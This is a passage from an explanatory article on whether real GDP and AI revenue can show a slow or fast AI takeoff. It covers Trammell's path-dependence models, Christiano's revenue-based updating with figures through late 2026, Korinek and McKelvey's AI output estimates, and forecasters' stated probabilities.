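where *σ*ᵢ is good *i*'s spending share and *g*ᵢ is the growth in its quantity *x*ᵢ. Shoppers adjust their purchases until prices are proportional to *U*ᵢ, the amount that one more unit of good *i* adds to *U*. The spending share of good *i* is therefore *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*U*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. Because *U* rises in proportion to the whole basket, the sum in the denominator equals *U* itself. Growth is then

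*g* = Σ*U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / *U*,

which is the growth rate of *U*. Since *U* depends only on what people consume now, the order of past events can't affect it, and higher output always means a basket that people prefer.

Actual preferences are not like this. A starving person spends nearly all their money on food, while a billionaire spends a tiny fraction. Preferences can also reverse when both options grow by the same factor. Most people would choose a loaf of bread over a crumb and one second of music, but would prefer a million crumbs and eleven days of music to a million loaves.

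Measured growth can also depend on who is rich when particular goods become more plentiful. Suppose two groups with different tastes take turns being rich. If each group's favourite goods multiply while that group is rich, those goods make up a large share of spending at the time, so measured growth is higher than if they had multiplied while the other group was rich.

In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an alternative history of the United States that matches the real one exactly in 1950 and 2025, but in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Unless preferences are shared, stable and homothetic, any figure for total growth from 1950 to 2025 is possible under some such history, even with perfect measurement. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists call work a quantity although it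 depends on the path an object takes. Ho objected only to the wording and accepted that output depends on history.

### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year once they are established. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good. As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less and less compared with an extra performance, so spending shifts towards music and output growth falls towards 1%.

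Suppose that people at some point spend equally on food and quartets, and that food spending then falls by just under 4% a year relative to spending on quartets.

| Years later | Food's share of spending | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Measured output rises about fivefold over the century. It would have risen 131-fold if nobody had invented quartets, even though people with quartets eat just as well and also have music.

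If the quartets then disappear, measured output can only fall further as their quantity drops to zero. People are left with the same food as in the world that never had quartets, and nothing else, but their recorded growth over the century is less than fivefold instead of 131-fold, an example of what economists call path dependence.

GDP is still useful for many comparisons. People usually live better when GDP is higher, whether the comparison is between countries or between years or centuries in the same country. Trammell shows that this could be true even if GDP were a terrible guide to which future to hope for. This would happen if each newly invented good grew more slowly than the last, so that long-run growth was 5% with one good, 2.5% with two and 5/*n* % with *n*. Richer countries would still be better off than poorer ones at any given date, but inventing more goods would improve people's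 lives while slowing measured growth.

Some new goods, such as semiconductors, grow quickly. Trammell gives two reasons why greater variety might still reduce measured growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers improve partly through experience, which they gain slowly while a product is expensive and few people buy it.

### Every good becomes free and growth stays constant

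In a more extreme model, Trammell lets the production of every good explode. It works as follows:

1. An endless line of goods waits to become cheap. Each can add only a limited amount to anyone's satisfaction.
2. The amount of good *n* that a given effort can produce at time *t* is 1/(*n* − *t*). It rises hyperbolically and becomes infinite at time *n*, when the good becomes free.
3. Free goods stop counting towards growth, although people can have as much of them as they like.
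4. People divide their money among the goods that are next in line. A good's spending share rises from zero when people first buy it, peaks, and returns to zero as it becomes free.
5. As a good approaches the date when it becomes free, its quantity grows ever faster but its spending share shrinks. The two effects cancel exactly, so total growth never changes.

Growth in the model is 400% per unit of time, but the unit is arbitrary. If the unit is a century, output grows by 4% a year forever, doubling about every 17 years, while one good after another becomes unlimited. Trammell's example of the *Canterbury Tales* fits this pattern, because readers now spend their money on newer books, which are still scarce.

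Trammell tentatively thinks something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites evidence from the economist James Bessen that as several important kinds of goods became more abundant, their share of spending rose and then fell. That supports the fourth step, but Trammell told Epoch AI that he had not yet measured the pattern closely.

In the model, goods become free at a constant pace, and people's total satisfaction rises by the same amount in each period. If AI made this whole process ten times faster, measured growth would be ten times higher. The model therefore shows how a separate explosion in each good can leave growth unchanged, but it doesn't show that a general acceleration wouldn't appear in measured growth.

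*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) independently reaches a similar result. If producers introduce a constant number of new goods each year, and each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, measured output can grow exponentially even though output of no single good does. But in Horii's model, measured growth is closely related to growth in the amount of money people would need to be equally well off without the changes, and tends to understate that growth.

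### How the order of inventions changes the result

A simpler example from *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), also by Trammell, shows the effect on the doubling test most clearly. An economy produces one good, and output grows by 2% a year. A breakthrough then automates production of that good and makes a new one possible. Productivity in both grows by 30% a year for 14 years, by which time the old good makes up only 1/67 of spending. From then on, the quantity of the old good doubles every year, but productivity in making the new one stops improving.

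Without the new good, measured growth would go from 2% to 30% to 100%. This is a slow takeoff, because output completes several four-year doublings before it doubles in one year. With the new good, measured growth goes from 2% to 30% and then drops to 1.5%, which is 1/67 of 100%. Output never doubles in one year, so the test can't classify the takeoff as slow or fast. Yet people with the new good can make the old one just as efficiently as people without it, and are better off.

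The order of events alone can also affect the result. In Trammell's example, once people buy both goods, they always spend as much on the old good as one unit of the new good costs. If they have three units of the new good, the old one accounts for a quarter of spending. Suppose that over five years, the quantity of the old good quadruples within a single year, and the quantity of the new good rises from zero to three units over the other four years.

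| Order of events | Growth of measured output | Output after five years | Doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old good quadruples, then the new good arrives | 300% in the first year, then 41% a year | × 16 | Fast takeoff |
| New good arrives, then the old good quadruples | 41% in every year | × 5.7 | Slow takeoff if a one-year doubling follows |

Both economies start and finish with the same goods. The old good's boom counts in full if it comes while people buy nothing else, but only a quarter as much, in logarithms, if it comes once the new good accounts for most of their spending.

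This example requires a new good to capture three-quarters of all spending in four years. No shift in modern experience has been nearly that fast, including the changes in information technology's share of output. Over the short periods in the doubling test, path dependence is therefore a serious problem only if AI very quickly changes what people buy, as well as how much they can make. It could be a bigger problem in a longer takeoff, because spending would have more time to shift.

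### A familiar effect of slow-growing sectors

Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 post, argued that the effect is still basically Baumol's cost disease. When some sectors improve quickly and others slowly, the slow ones take a growing share of spending and hold total growth down. Riedel changed the example so that both goods had always been available and productivity grew more slowly in one of them. Growth still fell towards the slower rate, even with no invention or automation. On this view, the surprising result comes from what people want, and AI gives no special reason to expect the pattern to change.

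Trammell was happy to call this Baumol's effect. But economists who use that effect to argue against explosive growth usually have in mind goods that only people can make, such as handicrafts, and it is hard to find one that people would want enough for it to hold back the whole economy. In Trammell's version, machines can make everything, and the slow-growing good is one that nobody would have produced without the technology that brought full automation. The good would arrive at the same time as the boom because the same technology would cause both.

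Riedel doubted that many such goods exist, since people could usually have made at least a little of a product before full automation. Riedel also expected fast growth as long as some people had goals with no natural limit, such as building planet-sized computers or exploring other galaxies. Trammell agreed that new goods alone probably wouldn't outweigh the direct boost from automation. He noted that new goods could also raise growth if their production expanded unusually fast. He has shown only that slow measured growth after full automation is possible, not that it is likely.

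### Self-replicating robots and the peak growth rate

Trammell himself makes a strong case for enormous growth. As in the earlier model of full automation, growth depends on how many robots each robot can build in a year. Trammell notes that an octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring a year. He thinks robots could do better, because an octopus egg has to build a whole animal by itself, while robots could use long, specialized supply chains.

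An economy that multiplied 250,000-fold in a year would double about 18 times, or once every three weeks. The comparison with octopuses assumes ample resources, which they don't have, so it is evidence about what physics allows, not about how soon anyone could build such machines. A Forethought interview offers a more modest estimate, based on records of what each industry buys from the others. These suggest that an economy with free labour could double about once a year, even with heavy regulation. That rate is almost exactly the doubling test's upper threshold, so whether a one-year doubling had occurred could depend on the choice of index.

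Trammell also argues that robots working 100 times faster than people could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. He sees two gaps in this argument. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding workers can't speed it up, and robots might change which goods people invent as well as how soon.

Trammell turns all this into rough probabilities:

- He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits output before growth has risen more than tenfold. It might be natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths or the human touch.
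- In the remaining two-thirds of cases, he gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times its present rate, and a one in four chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times that rate.

The chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate is therefore 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. His central estimate for a fully automated world is still growth millions of times faster than today's.

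Ten times today's growth is about 31% a year, which would double output in under three years, but doubling it in one year takes growth of 100%. So on Trammell's estimates, there is roughly an even chance that the test never classifies takeoff as slow or fast. The chance could be somewhat higher, because growth of 60% a year would not double output in one year either. It could also be somewhat lower, because he counts a peak only if it lasts long enough for output to grow tenfold, so his estimates could miss a single year in which output doubled.

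Measured output could grow enormously without ever doubling within a year. At 30% annual growth, it would be about 700 times larger after 25 years. Some of the limits on measured growth would also be matters of choice. If beaches and historical artefacts came to dominate spending, a government could make measured growth explode again by banning people from renting them out. Like the ban on string quartets in the earlier example, this would raise measured growth without making anyone better off.

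### Different measures for different questions

Trammell doesn't think any general-purpose replacement for real output exists. Riedel considered two candidates and rejected both. One counts how many of today's baskets of goods a future economy could afford, but the count would eventually depend almost entirely on whichever good in the basket had improved least. The other values output at old prices, but at 1949 prices a single year's production of transistors would now be worth billions of times world output.

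Trammell suggests tracking energy consumption to measure how fast civilization is using up the resources of the universe. Energy consumption would rise as machine industry expanded, whatever the machines were making and whether or not anyone paid for it. But it would miss a takeoff that relied on better software running on existing computers, and, like output, it is a weak indicator of who holds power.

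To measure how well off people are, he favours a measure based on the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. In an example from Pethokoukis (2026), *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers who want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 are valuing a statistical life at $10 million.

That value is high when life is good, and also when an extra dollar matters little. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use interest rates. If people save willingly at a high interest rate without saving more, they must expect an extra dollar to matter less to them later. The growth of lifetime welfare is then

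*g*_*W* = *g*_VSL + *ρ* − *i*,

where *g*_VSL is growth in the value of a statistical life, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *i* is the interest rate. The formula needs no price index and covers new goods, health and freedom without listing them. In a baseline calculation for the United States between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life grows by 6.0% a year, the discount rate is 1% and the interest rate averages 4.7%. Welfare therefore grows by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold in total, whereas conventional methods show it only doubling.

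These results are fragile, because an error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes estimated welfare growth by the same amount. If the right interest rate were four points above the rate on Treasury bills, welfare would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the baseline in Trammell and Jones' slides has welfare falling by 0.5% a year after 1980. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell adds that people may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to the quality of their lives, such as losing their belief in heaven. Estimates of the value of life are also too infrequent and inconsistent to show whether welfare doubled within a few years, so the measure could not replace output in a doubling test.

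Trammell tentatively accepts real output growth as a measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending is a reasonable guide to their attention. Measured growth between two states of the economy depends on the path between them, but this isn't a defect for this purpose, because the same overall change can feel more or less wild depending on what people live through on the way.

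## AI's own revenue and output as an earlier signal

World output is a late indicator of takeoff, because AI can hardly move it until AI makes up a sizeable part of the economy. In 2023 Christiano suggested looking earlier, at how large AI's economic effect becomes before AI is powerful enough to double output each year. If takeoff is slow, he argued, general AI systems will by then be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year, and automating the rest of the economy will look like a continuation of the trend. If takeoff is fast, they will be earning much less.

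### Christiano's calculation

Christiano guessed that general AI systems built on very large neural networks would earn about $1 billion in 2023. He didn't know how much AI would earn before a fast takeoff, so he considered everything from $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, a little less than he expected in a slow takeoff. That range covers six factors of ten, and he treated each as equally likely.

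If annual revenue has reached *R* without explosive growth, the fraction of the range that AI has already passed is

*f* = log₁₀(*R* / $10 million) / 6.

At $1 billion, *f* is log₁₀(100) / 6, or one-third. Someone with this version of the fast-takeoff view should have given a one-third chance that explosive growth would start before revenue reached $1 billion, and a two-thirds chance that it wouldn't. Someone who expected a slow takeoff would have been sure that it wouldn't. The evidence therefore favours slow takeoff by a factor of

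1 / (1 − *f*) = 1 / (2/3) = 3/2.

A person who started with even odds would move to a 60% chance of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, *f* is two-thirds and the factor is 3.

### Whether a fast takeoff implies low revenue

Another AI safety researcher, who thought a fast takeoff probable, replied that his view had no implications for how much present-day AI would earn, because he expected transformative AI to need a design importantly different from today's language models. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which physicists don't fault for having no bearing on the half-life of tritium.

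Christiano answered that a claim about the speed of takeoff can't be so detached from existing AI. If systems like today's transform the world, takeoff is slow whatever comes afterwards. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that such systems won't transform the world, and enough AI revenue would count against that belief. He accepted that the evidence might all arrive late, since someone who was sure that AI revenue would reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion would have no reason to update until it passed $1 trillion. But he wanted to know what principle would allow $1 trillion and rule out $10 trillion.

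He thought the most realistic way to avoid the argument was to expect a decisive system very soon. Weaker AI might then be able to earn trillions, but the decisive system would arrive before it had done so.

Christiano also conceded that revenue could never provide similar evidence for a fast takeoff. He compared this to a disagreement between one person who expects the world to end on a known date and another who expects it to end at some random time before then. As long as the world survives, the second person's view can only become less likely.

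The critic's best point about the bottom of the range was that it would have been unreasonable to expect AI revenue to stop below $1 billion, so reaching that figure was no surprise on either view. Translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious to him that training a neural network to imitate people would let it handle customer support or write useful code.

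### Revenue in late 2026

The calculation can now use much larger numbers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, through August 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure hadn't changed in two months.

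| Date | Annualized revenue | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Christiano's guess) | $1 billion | 1.5 |
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 1.6 |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 1.9 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 2.4 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.0 |
| End of October 2026 | about $130 billion | 3.2 |

Someone who started with even odds would now give slow takeoff a 76% chance. Christiano had expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, and the two companies passed that amount in 2025.

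Other ways of measuring revenue give similar results. Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and OpenAI told investors that it made $10 billion in revenue that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined revenue comes to $108 billion when annualized, which gives a factor of 3.0. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion in August, which gives a factor of 3.5.

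These totals are imprecise. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic counts the full price. Broader definitions of AI revenue change the totals much more. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists published totals for 2025 that range from $37 billion, for American companies' spending on generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. The first would give a factor of 2.5 and the second 7.2, although the second covers much more than the general systems Christiano had in mind.

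The assumed range matters even more than the revenue figure. The next table keeps revenue at $130 billion and changes the limits.

| Range of AI revenue before a fast takeoff | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 |
| $60 billion to $10 trillion | 1.2 |

If the critic was right that AI was always going to earn at least as much as the translation industry, AI's current revenue is very weak evidence about whether takeoff will be slow or fast.

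Christiano also suggested a more generous upper limit of $100 trillion, and the doubling test supports the higher figure. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, so AI revenue of $10 trillion, his original limit, would be only about 8% of it. AI revenue could easily reach that level without world output having doubled in four years. In the additive model, for example, AI output that grows tenfold a year produces a fast takeoff, but the one-year doubling begins only when AI output is about an eighth of human output, or some $15 trillion, which is above the original limit.

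### Whether the growth is slowing

The growth rate of AI revenue matters for takeoff as well as the total. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Between January and August 2026, it grew at a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 in a full year. You and Bye think almost no company of that size has ever grown this fast.

Growth has since slowed. The increase from $105 billion to $130 billion took about three months, a pace of roughly 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's quarterly results were almost 20% below its own projections. Earlier reports had put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion, but Epoch AI now treats a later *Financial Times* report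 as superseding them, so a few months' figures deserve little weight. Growth of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year, and the recent estimates fall on both sides of the additive model's border of about threefold a year.

You and Bye distinguish two sources of growth. New models can do things earlier ones couldn't, and existing models spread to more users and tasks. Revenue can keep multiplying for as long as the models improve if each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, but it will level off within a few years if most of the growth comes from people discovering a single new product. They calculate that revenue tripling every year would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI reshapes the whole economy. They don't offer the calculation as a reasonable forecast.

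Revenue also understates growth in the work AI does, because the price of AI is falling. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Christiano worried that revenue also depends on whether transactions happen within or between companies, since large technology companies might use most of their AI themselves. He suggested that AI's costs might be a more robust measure.

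### Estimating output from electricity and chips

A cost-based estimate now exists for the United States. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, work out how much computing AI data centres perform and what it would cost to rent. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in his other posts. Their method has five steps:

1. They take projections of the electricity that AI data centres use, and divide it among types of chip using data on which chips companies own and how much power each draws. This gives the hours each type of chip runs.
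2. They multiply those hours by the lowest contract price for renting each type of chip, which gives total spending on AI computing.
3. They assume that half of the computing goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and research.
4. For inference, they follow the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) falls by 97% a year. Models also write answers 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a given result falls by 94%, or about 16-fold.
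5. For training, they use an earlier estimate that better algorithms roughly triple what a given amount of computing achieves each year.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing power, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

Spending grew by about 144% a year. Adjusted for quality, inference grew about 39-fold a year, training about ninefold, and total AI output by more than 2,000%.

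That total depends on the choice of index. A simple average of the two growth factors gives the published 2024 figure of 2,290%. Since inference and training have equal shares of spending in both years, a Fisher index would give about 1,750%. The difference is large because one part grew more than four times as much as the other. Both figures are far higher than any growth rate economists have measured for a whole industry.

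Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" by treating all data centres and AI laboratories as an island economy that sells AI services to everyone else, invests in its own models, and imports its electricity and labour. At current prices, the island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. In chained 2023 dollars it was $31 trillion, up from $42 billion in 2023. That is about the size of the American economy, but nobody could or would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. A quality-adjusted total is therefore a poor measure of AI's importance when prices fall this fast.

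Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that their work relies on strong assumptions. They have little more than anecdotes to support the equal split between inference and training. They hold each chip's rental price constant and have little information on AI companies' profit margins. A second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, puts spending growth at 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. The 2024 figure is twice the growth that the electricity method gives for the United States.

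The biggest doubt about estimates based on benchmarks is that they measure AI's potential more accurately than the benefit people get from using it. A model that matches last year's score at a sixteenth of the price is worth sixteen times as much per dollar only if buyers have sixteen times as much equally valuable work for it. People often use powerful models for simple tasks or ones that bring them little benefit.

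### Why GDP hides most of this

Most AI services are intermediate goods, like the flour a baker buys. Suppose a consulting firm sells a report for $1,000 and spends $100 of that on AI. GDP counts only the $1,000. If the AI becomes sixteen times better and the firm still sells the same report for $1,000, GDP doesn't change. It rises only if the firm sells more reports, if it needs fewer people and they produce something elsewhere, or if the report improves and statisticians measure the improvement.

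Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper limit for the missing growth. If every improvement in AI's quality had passed straight through to final goods, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They don't think anything like this happened, and they don't claim that mismeasurement of AI has yet made a material difference to the headline figures. They are concerned about what happens later, and in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), a shorter policy brief, they propose that statistical agencies start keeping separate accounts for AI now.

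This could change later because AI may replace human work. Earlier technologies such as semiconductors and the internet mostly helped people do their work, so the amount of human work limited the gains. If AI replaces that work, Korinek and McKelvey expect its price to depend on what people charge for the same job. The price might then stop falling so quickly, and growth in AI's capacity could start to appear in GDP, possibly abruptly.

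A rough calculation shows how large AI's share of spending would have to be to produce these doublings. In a chained index, a good whose quantity multiplies by 18.5 each year (the Fisher figure above) raises total output by a factor of about 18.5^*s* a year, where *s* is its spending share. With everything else constant, output would grow fast enough to double in four years at a share of 6%, and in one year at 24%. If AI's share doubled every year, with ordinary growth elsewhere, takeoff would barely count as slow. If the share tripled every year, takeoff would be fast. These figures assume that quality keeps improving at the present pace while AI's share grows, which Korinek and McKelvey doubt, and that the improvements are worth as much as the benchmarks imply. AI services now account for well under 1% of spending.

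GDP excludes free services. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) estimates that American consumers' benefit from generative AI, beyond what they paid for it, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That increase is about 0.2% of American output, which would be a meaningful addition to a normal year's growth but is far below the 19% a year needed for output to double in four years.

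### Investment, growth and productivity

AI contributes to output more directly through investment, because data centres are final goods. According to DeLong's summary in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while chip makers earned from a build-out of about $100 billion.

There is dispute over how much this investment has added to American growth, partly because of imports. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so American output rises by only $40. An estimate that ignores the imports would be two and a half times as high as one that subtracts them. The imports don't reduce the effect on world output, because the chips count as Taiwan's production. It is also hard to know what the same money, workers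 and electricity would have produced without the boom.

Investment spending adds to growth only in years when it rises. Dubach puts the largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at almost $690 billion, or around 0.6% of world output. Spending the same amount in 2027 would add nothing to that year's growth. To add one percentage point to world growth, AI investment would have to rise by about $1.2 trillion in one year.

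The size of the investment bears on the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had thought it close to impossible that AI would attract trillions of dollars. Anthropic alone has now committed $895 billion to computing and infrastructure. Sacra notes that about half of this falls due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045, so most of it has not yet been paid.

The world economy is still growing by only a little over 3% a year. American output per hour has grown faster recently, by 2.4% a year since 2022 compared with 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI probably isn't the reason. Output has grown at much the same rate as before, while annual growth in hours worked has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. CSIS attributes this slowdown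 to companies letting go of workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 in the hope of a recovery.

Several findings support that explanation:

- Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more equipment can't explain. Once economists allow for how intensively firms use both, it grew by only 0.07% in the year to March 2026.
- The industries that had held on to the most surplus workers later cut the growth of their hours the most.
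- CSIS tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated.
- During the internet boom, output itself sped up, to about 5% a year between 1995 and 2000. In the quieter early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, hours of work were still rising.

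The comparison between industries is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because it ends in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $6.5 billion, around 0.02% of American output. Spending that small could hardly have affected whole industries, however capable AI was. The economy-wide figure is more informative because it runs into 2026, but it also ends before most of this year's growth in AI revenue.

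### Why benefits arrive late

Access to AI is very widespread. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to over 470,000 employees. Heavy use is much more concentrated. About 11,900 customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, so much of Anthropic's growth comes from organizations that had already adopted its models and now use them more.

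Speeding up one task doesn't raise a business's output until the business makes other changes. The accounting firm PwC reports that AI cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. This sevenfold speedup raises the insurer's output only if the insurer finds more customers or moves its underwriters to other useful work, and both take time. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy.

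A new technology can lower measured productivity at first. For example, a company with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year might take ten of them off their usual work for two years to redesign its procedures around AI. Measured output would fall from $10 million to $9 million a year, and productivity would fall by 10%, because the redesigned procedures are valuable but don't count as output. If output rose to $12 million when the project ended, measured growth would be 33%, although the company would be producing only 20% more than before the project. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

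CSIS allows for something like this. It finds that investment in measured capital has been growing more slowly than before, which is hard to reconcile with a technology boom unless a lot of investment is going unmeasured. But the J-curve could plausibly hide only a percentage point or two of growth. For true growth of 19% a year to look like 3%, companies everywhere would have to divert more than an eighth of their work to unmeasured investment in the first year, and a quarter by the second.

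### Capabilities that have yet to reach output

AI's abilities have advanced much faster than any of these economic figures. In the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that people who work on AI cannot reconcile its capabilities with an economy that stays normal. A reader fairly replied that GDP is a trailing indicator, used to establish whether a transformation is happening.

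A 2026 advance in biology shows how long AI progress can take to affect economic output. The research organization Biohub released ESMFold2, a model that predicts and designs proteins. It designed small proteins to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology research, and in laboratory tests between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked. According to Import AI, this shortens to hours or days a search that used to rely on large-scale screening. Any medicine that results will need clinical trials, so it will take years to affect the output of the health-care industry.

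In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 copies of Claude had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function scientists are still investigating. The copies used 210 million tokens, which would have cost at most $10,500 at $50 per million, the highest price Sacra lists for an Anthropic model. If an outside laboratory had bought the work, the purchase would have added no more than that to measured GDP, however important the enzyme system turns out to be.

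Software has had a far shorter delay. One explanation You and Bye consider for this year's growth is that coding agents became able to handle much more work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the following quarter. A coding agent needs no clinical trial, factory or planning permission, and people can start using it the day it comes out.

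OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by about $100 billion between January and October. Even if every dollar had added to the world's final output, growth would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary world growth is therefore expected at this stage. It doesn't show that AI is useless, and it doesn't by itself make an abrupt takeoff more likely. A steadily widening gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effect would be more worrying, because it would mean that new systems were arriving faster than businesses could use the old ones, which is how Kokotajlo's "sonic boom" begins.

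The speed of adoption in software fits Christiano's expectation that AI products would spread before much better ones replaced them. But software is also what AI companies need most for their own research. Booming sales of coding agents are therefore also consistent with the version of a fast takeoff that Christiano considered coherent, in which AI takes over that research while factories and power stations barely change. AI revenue would better distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one if it began to rise in manufacturing, logistics and other physical industries within months of each new model.

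## Who uses output thresholds and what others use instead

The doubling test has spread mainly among people who study the risks of AI, including AI Impacts and the forecasters on Metaculus. In April 2025, the forecasters' combined estimate was a 57% chance of a yes, and it was the same that September, after only one more person had made a forecast. Other researchers kept a growth threshold but no longer required the growth to happen.

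### The growth AI could cause

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. Ten times today's growth is about 30% a year. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that Cotra's definition seemed to have become the standard one. He thought it much better than waiting for the first year in which world output doubles.

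Cotra defines transformative AI by the effect it could have on output, whereas the doubling test measures actual output. Suppose software that met her definition appeared in 2030, but companies took eight years to put it to use. Cotra would date transformative AI to 2030, while world output might not complete a four-year doubling until about 2040. Unhelpful regulators can also delay the doubling without changing her date.

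This definition depends on how much growth a hypothetical rollout would have produced, which nobody can observe. Two economists could agree on everything AI did in 2030 and still disagree about whether it was transformative, because their estimates of that growth could differ. It is also unclear whether an illegal use can count as profitable. And since the definition concerns only one level of growth, it doesn't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one.

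*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and leaves growth out of its definition of transformative AI. The paper defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than unaided people. Faster growth is then a prediction about such AI, and it could turn out to be wrong, for instance if electricity or chips ran short.

### Stated probabilities

Besides the forecasters on Metaculus, a few participants in the takeoff debate have given their own probabilities, mostly in online comments. Around December 2021, Christiano wrote that he put about 30% on a fast takeoff by the doubling test. Another participant put 70% on slow takeoff and 30% on fast.

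Christiano's 30% for fast takeoff doesn't imply 70% for slow takeoff. He also gave roughly 10–20% to there being no "singularity" at all, and a similar chance to a single power halting growth before output could double in four years. Neither outcome meets the strict test for slow takeoff. If the two don't overlap, about 30–50% remains for slow takeoff, though he was speaking loosely. He later raised his figure for fast takeoff to 40–50%.

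Around the same time, Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of a fast takeoff in his own, intuitive sense of the term, and said his figure would be more like 85% by the doubling test.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have given a number. A colleague's summary, which he apparently endorsed, put his probability for Christiano's forecast far below 30% because many things have to go right. It must be possible to build AI that transforms the economy without being superintelligent. Developers must choose to build it, businesses must find large uses for it, regulators must allow those uses, and nothing stronger may arrive in the meantime. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance, all five would hold only 33% of the time. But they are not independent, since a world that invests heavily in useful AI is also likely to adopt it. A fast takeoff also has conditions, including that output ever doubles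 within a year.

Statements since then have mostly leaned towards fast takeoff. One forecaster offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's prediction would fail, because AI's capabilities were growing much faster than its economic value. Eight years after Christiano's essay, another argued that if takeoff has already begun, Christiano would call it fast, because the world is clearly not yet transformed, but doubted that it had begun. Others replied that with no doubling yet in sight, there has been little chance to learn which kind of takeoff it will be. These comments come from a small group of people who read one another's arguments, so they are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how likely either outcome is.

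### Why shorter timelines make a fast takeoff likelier

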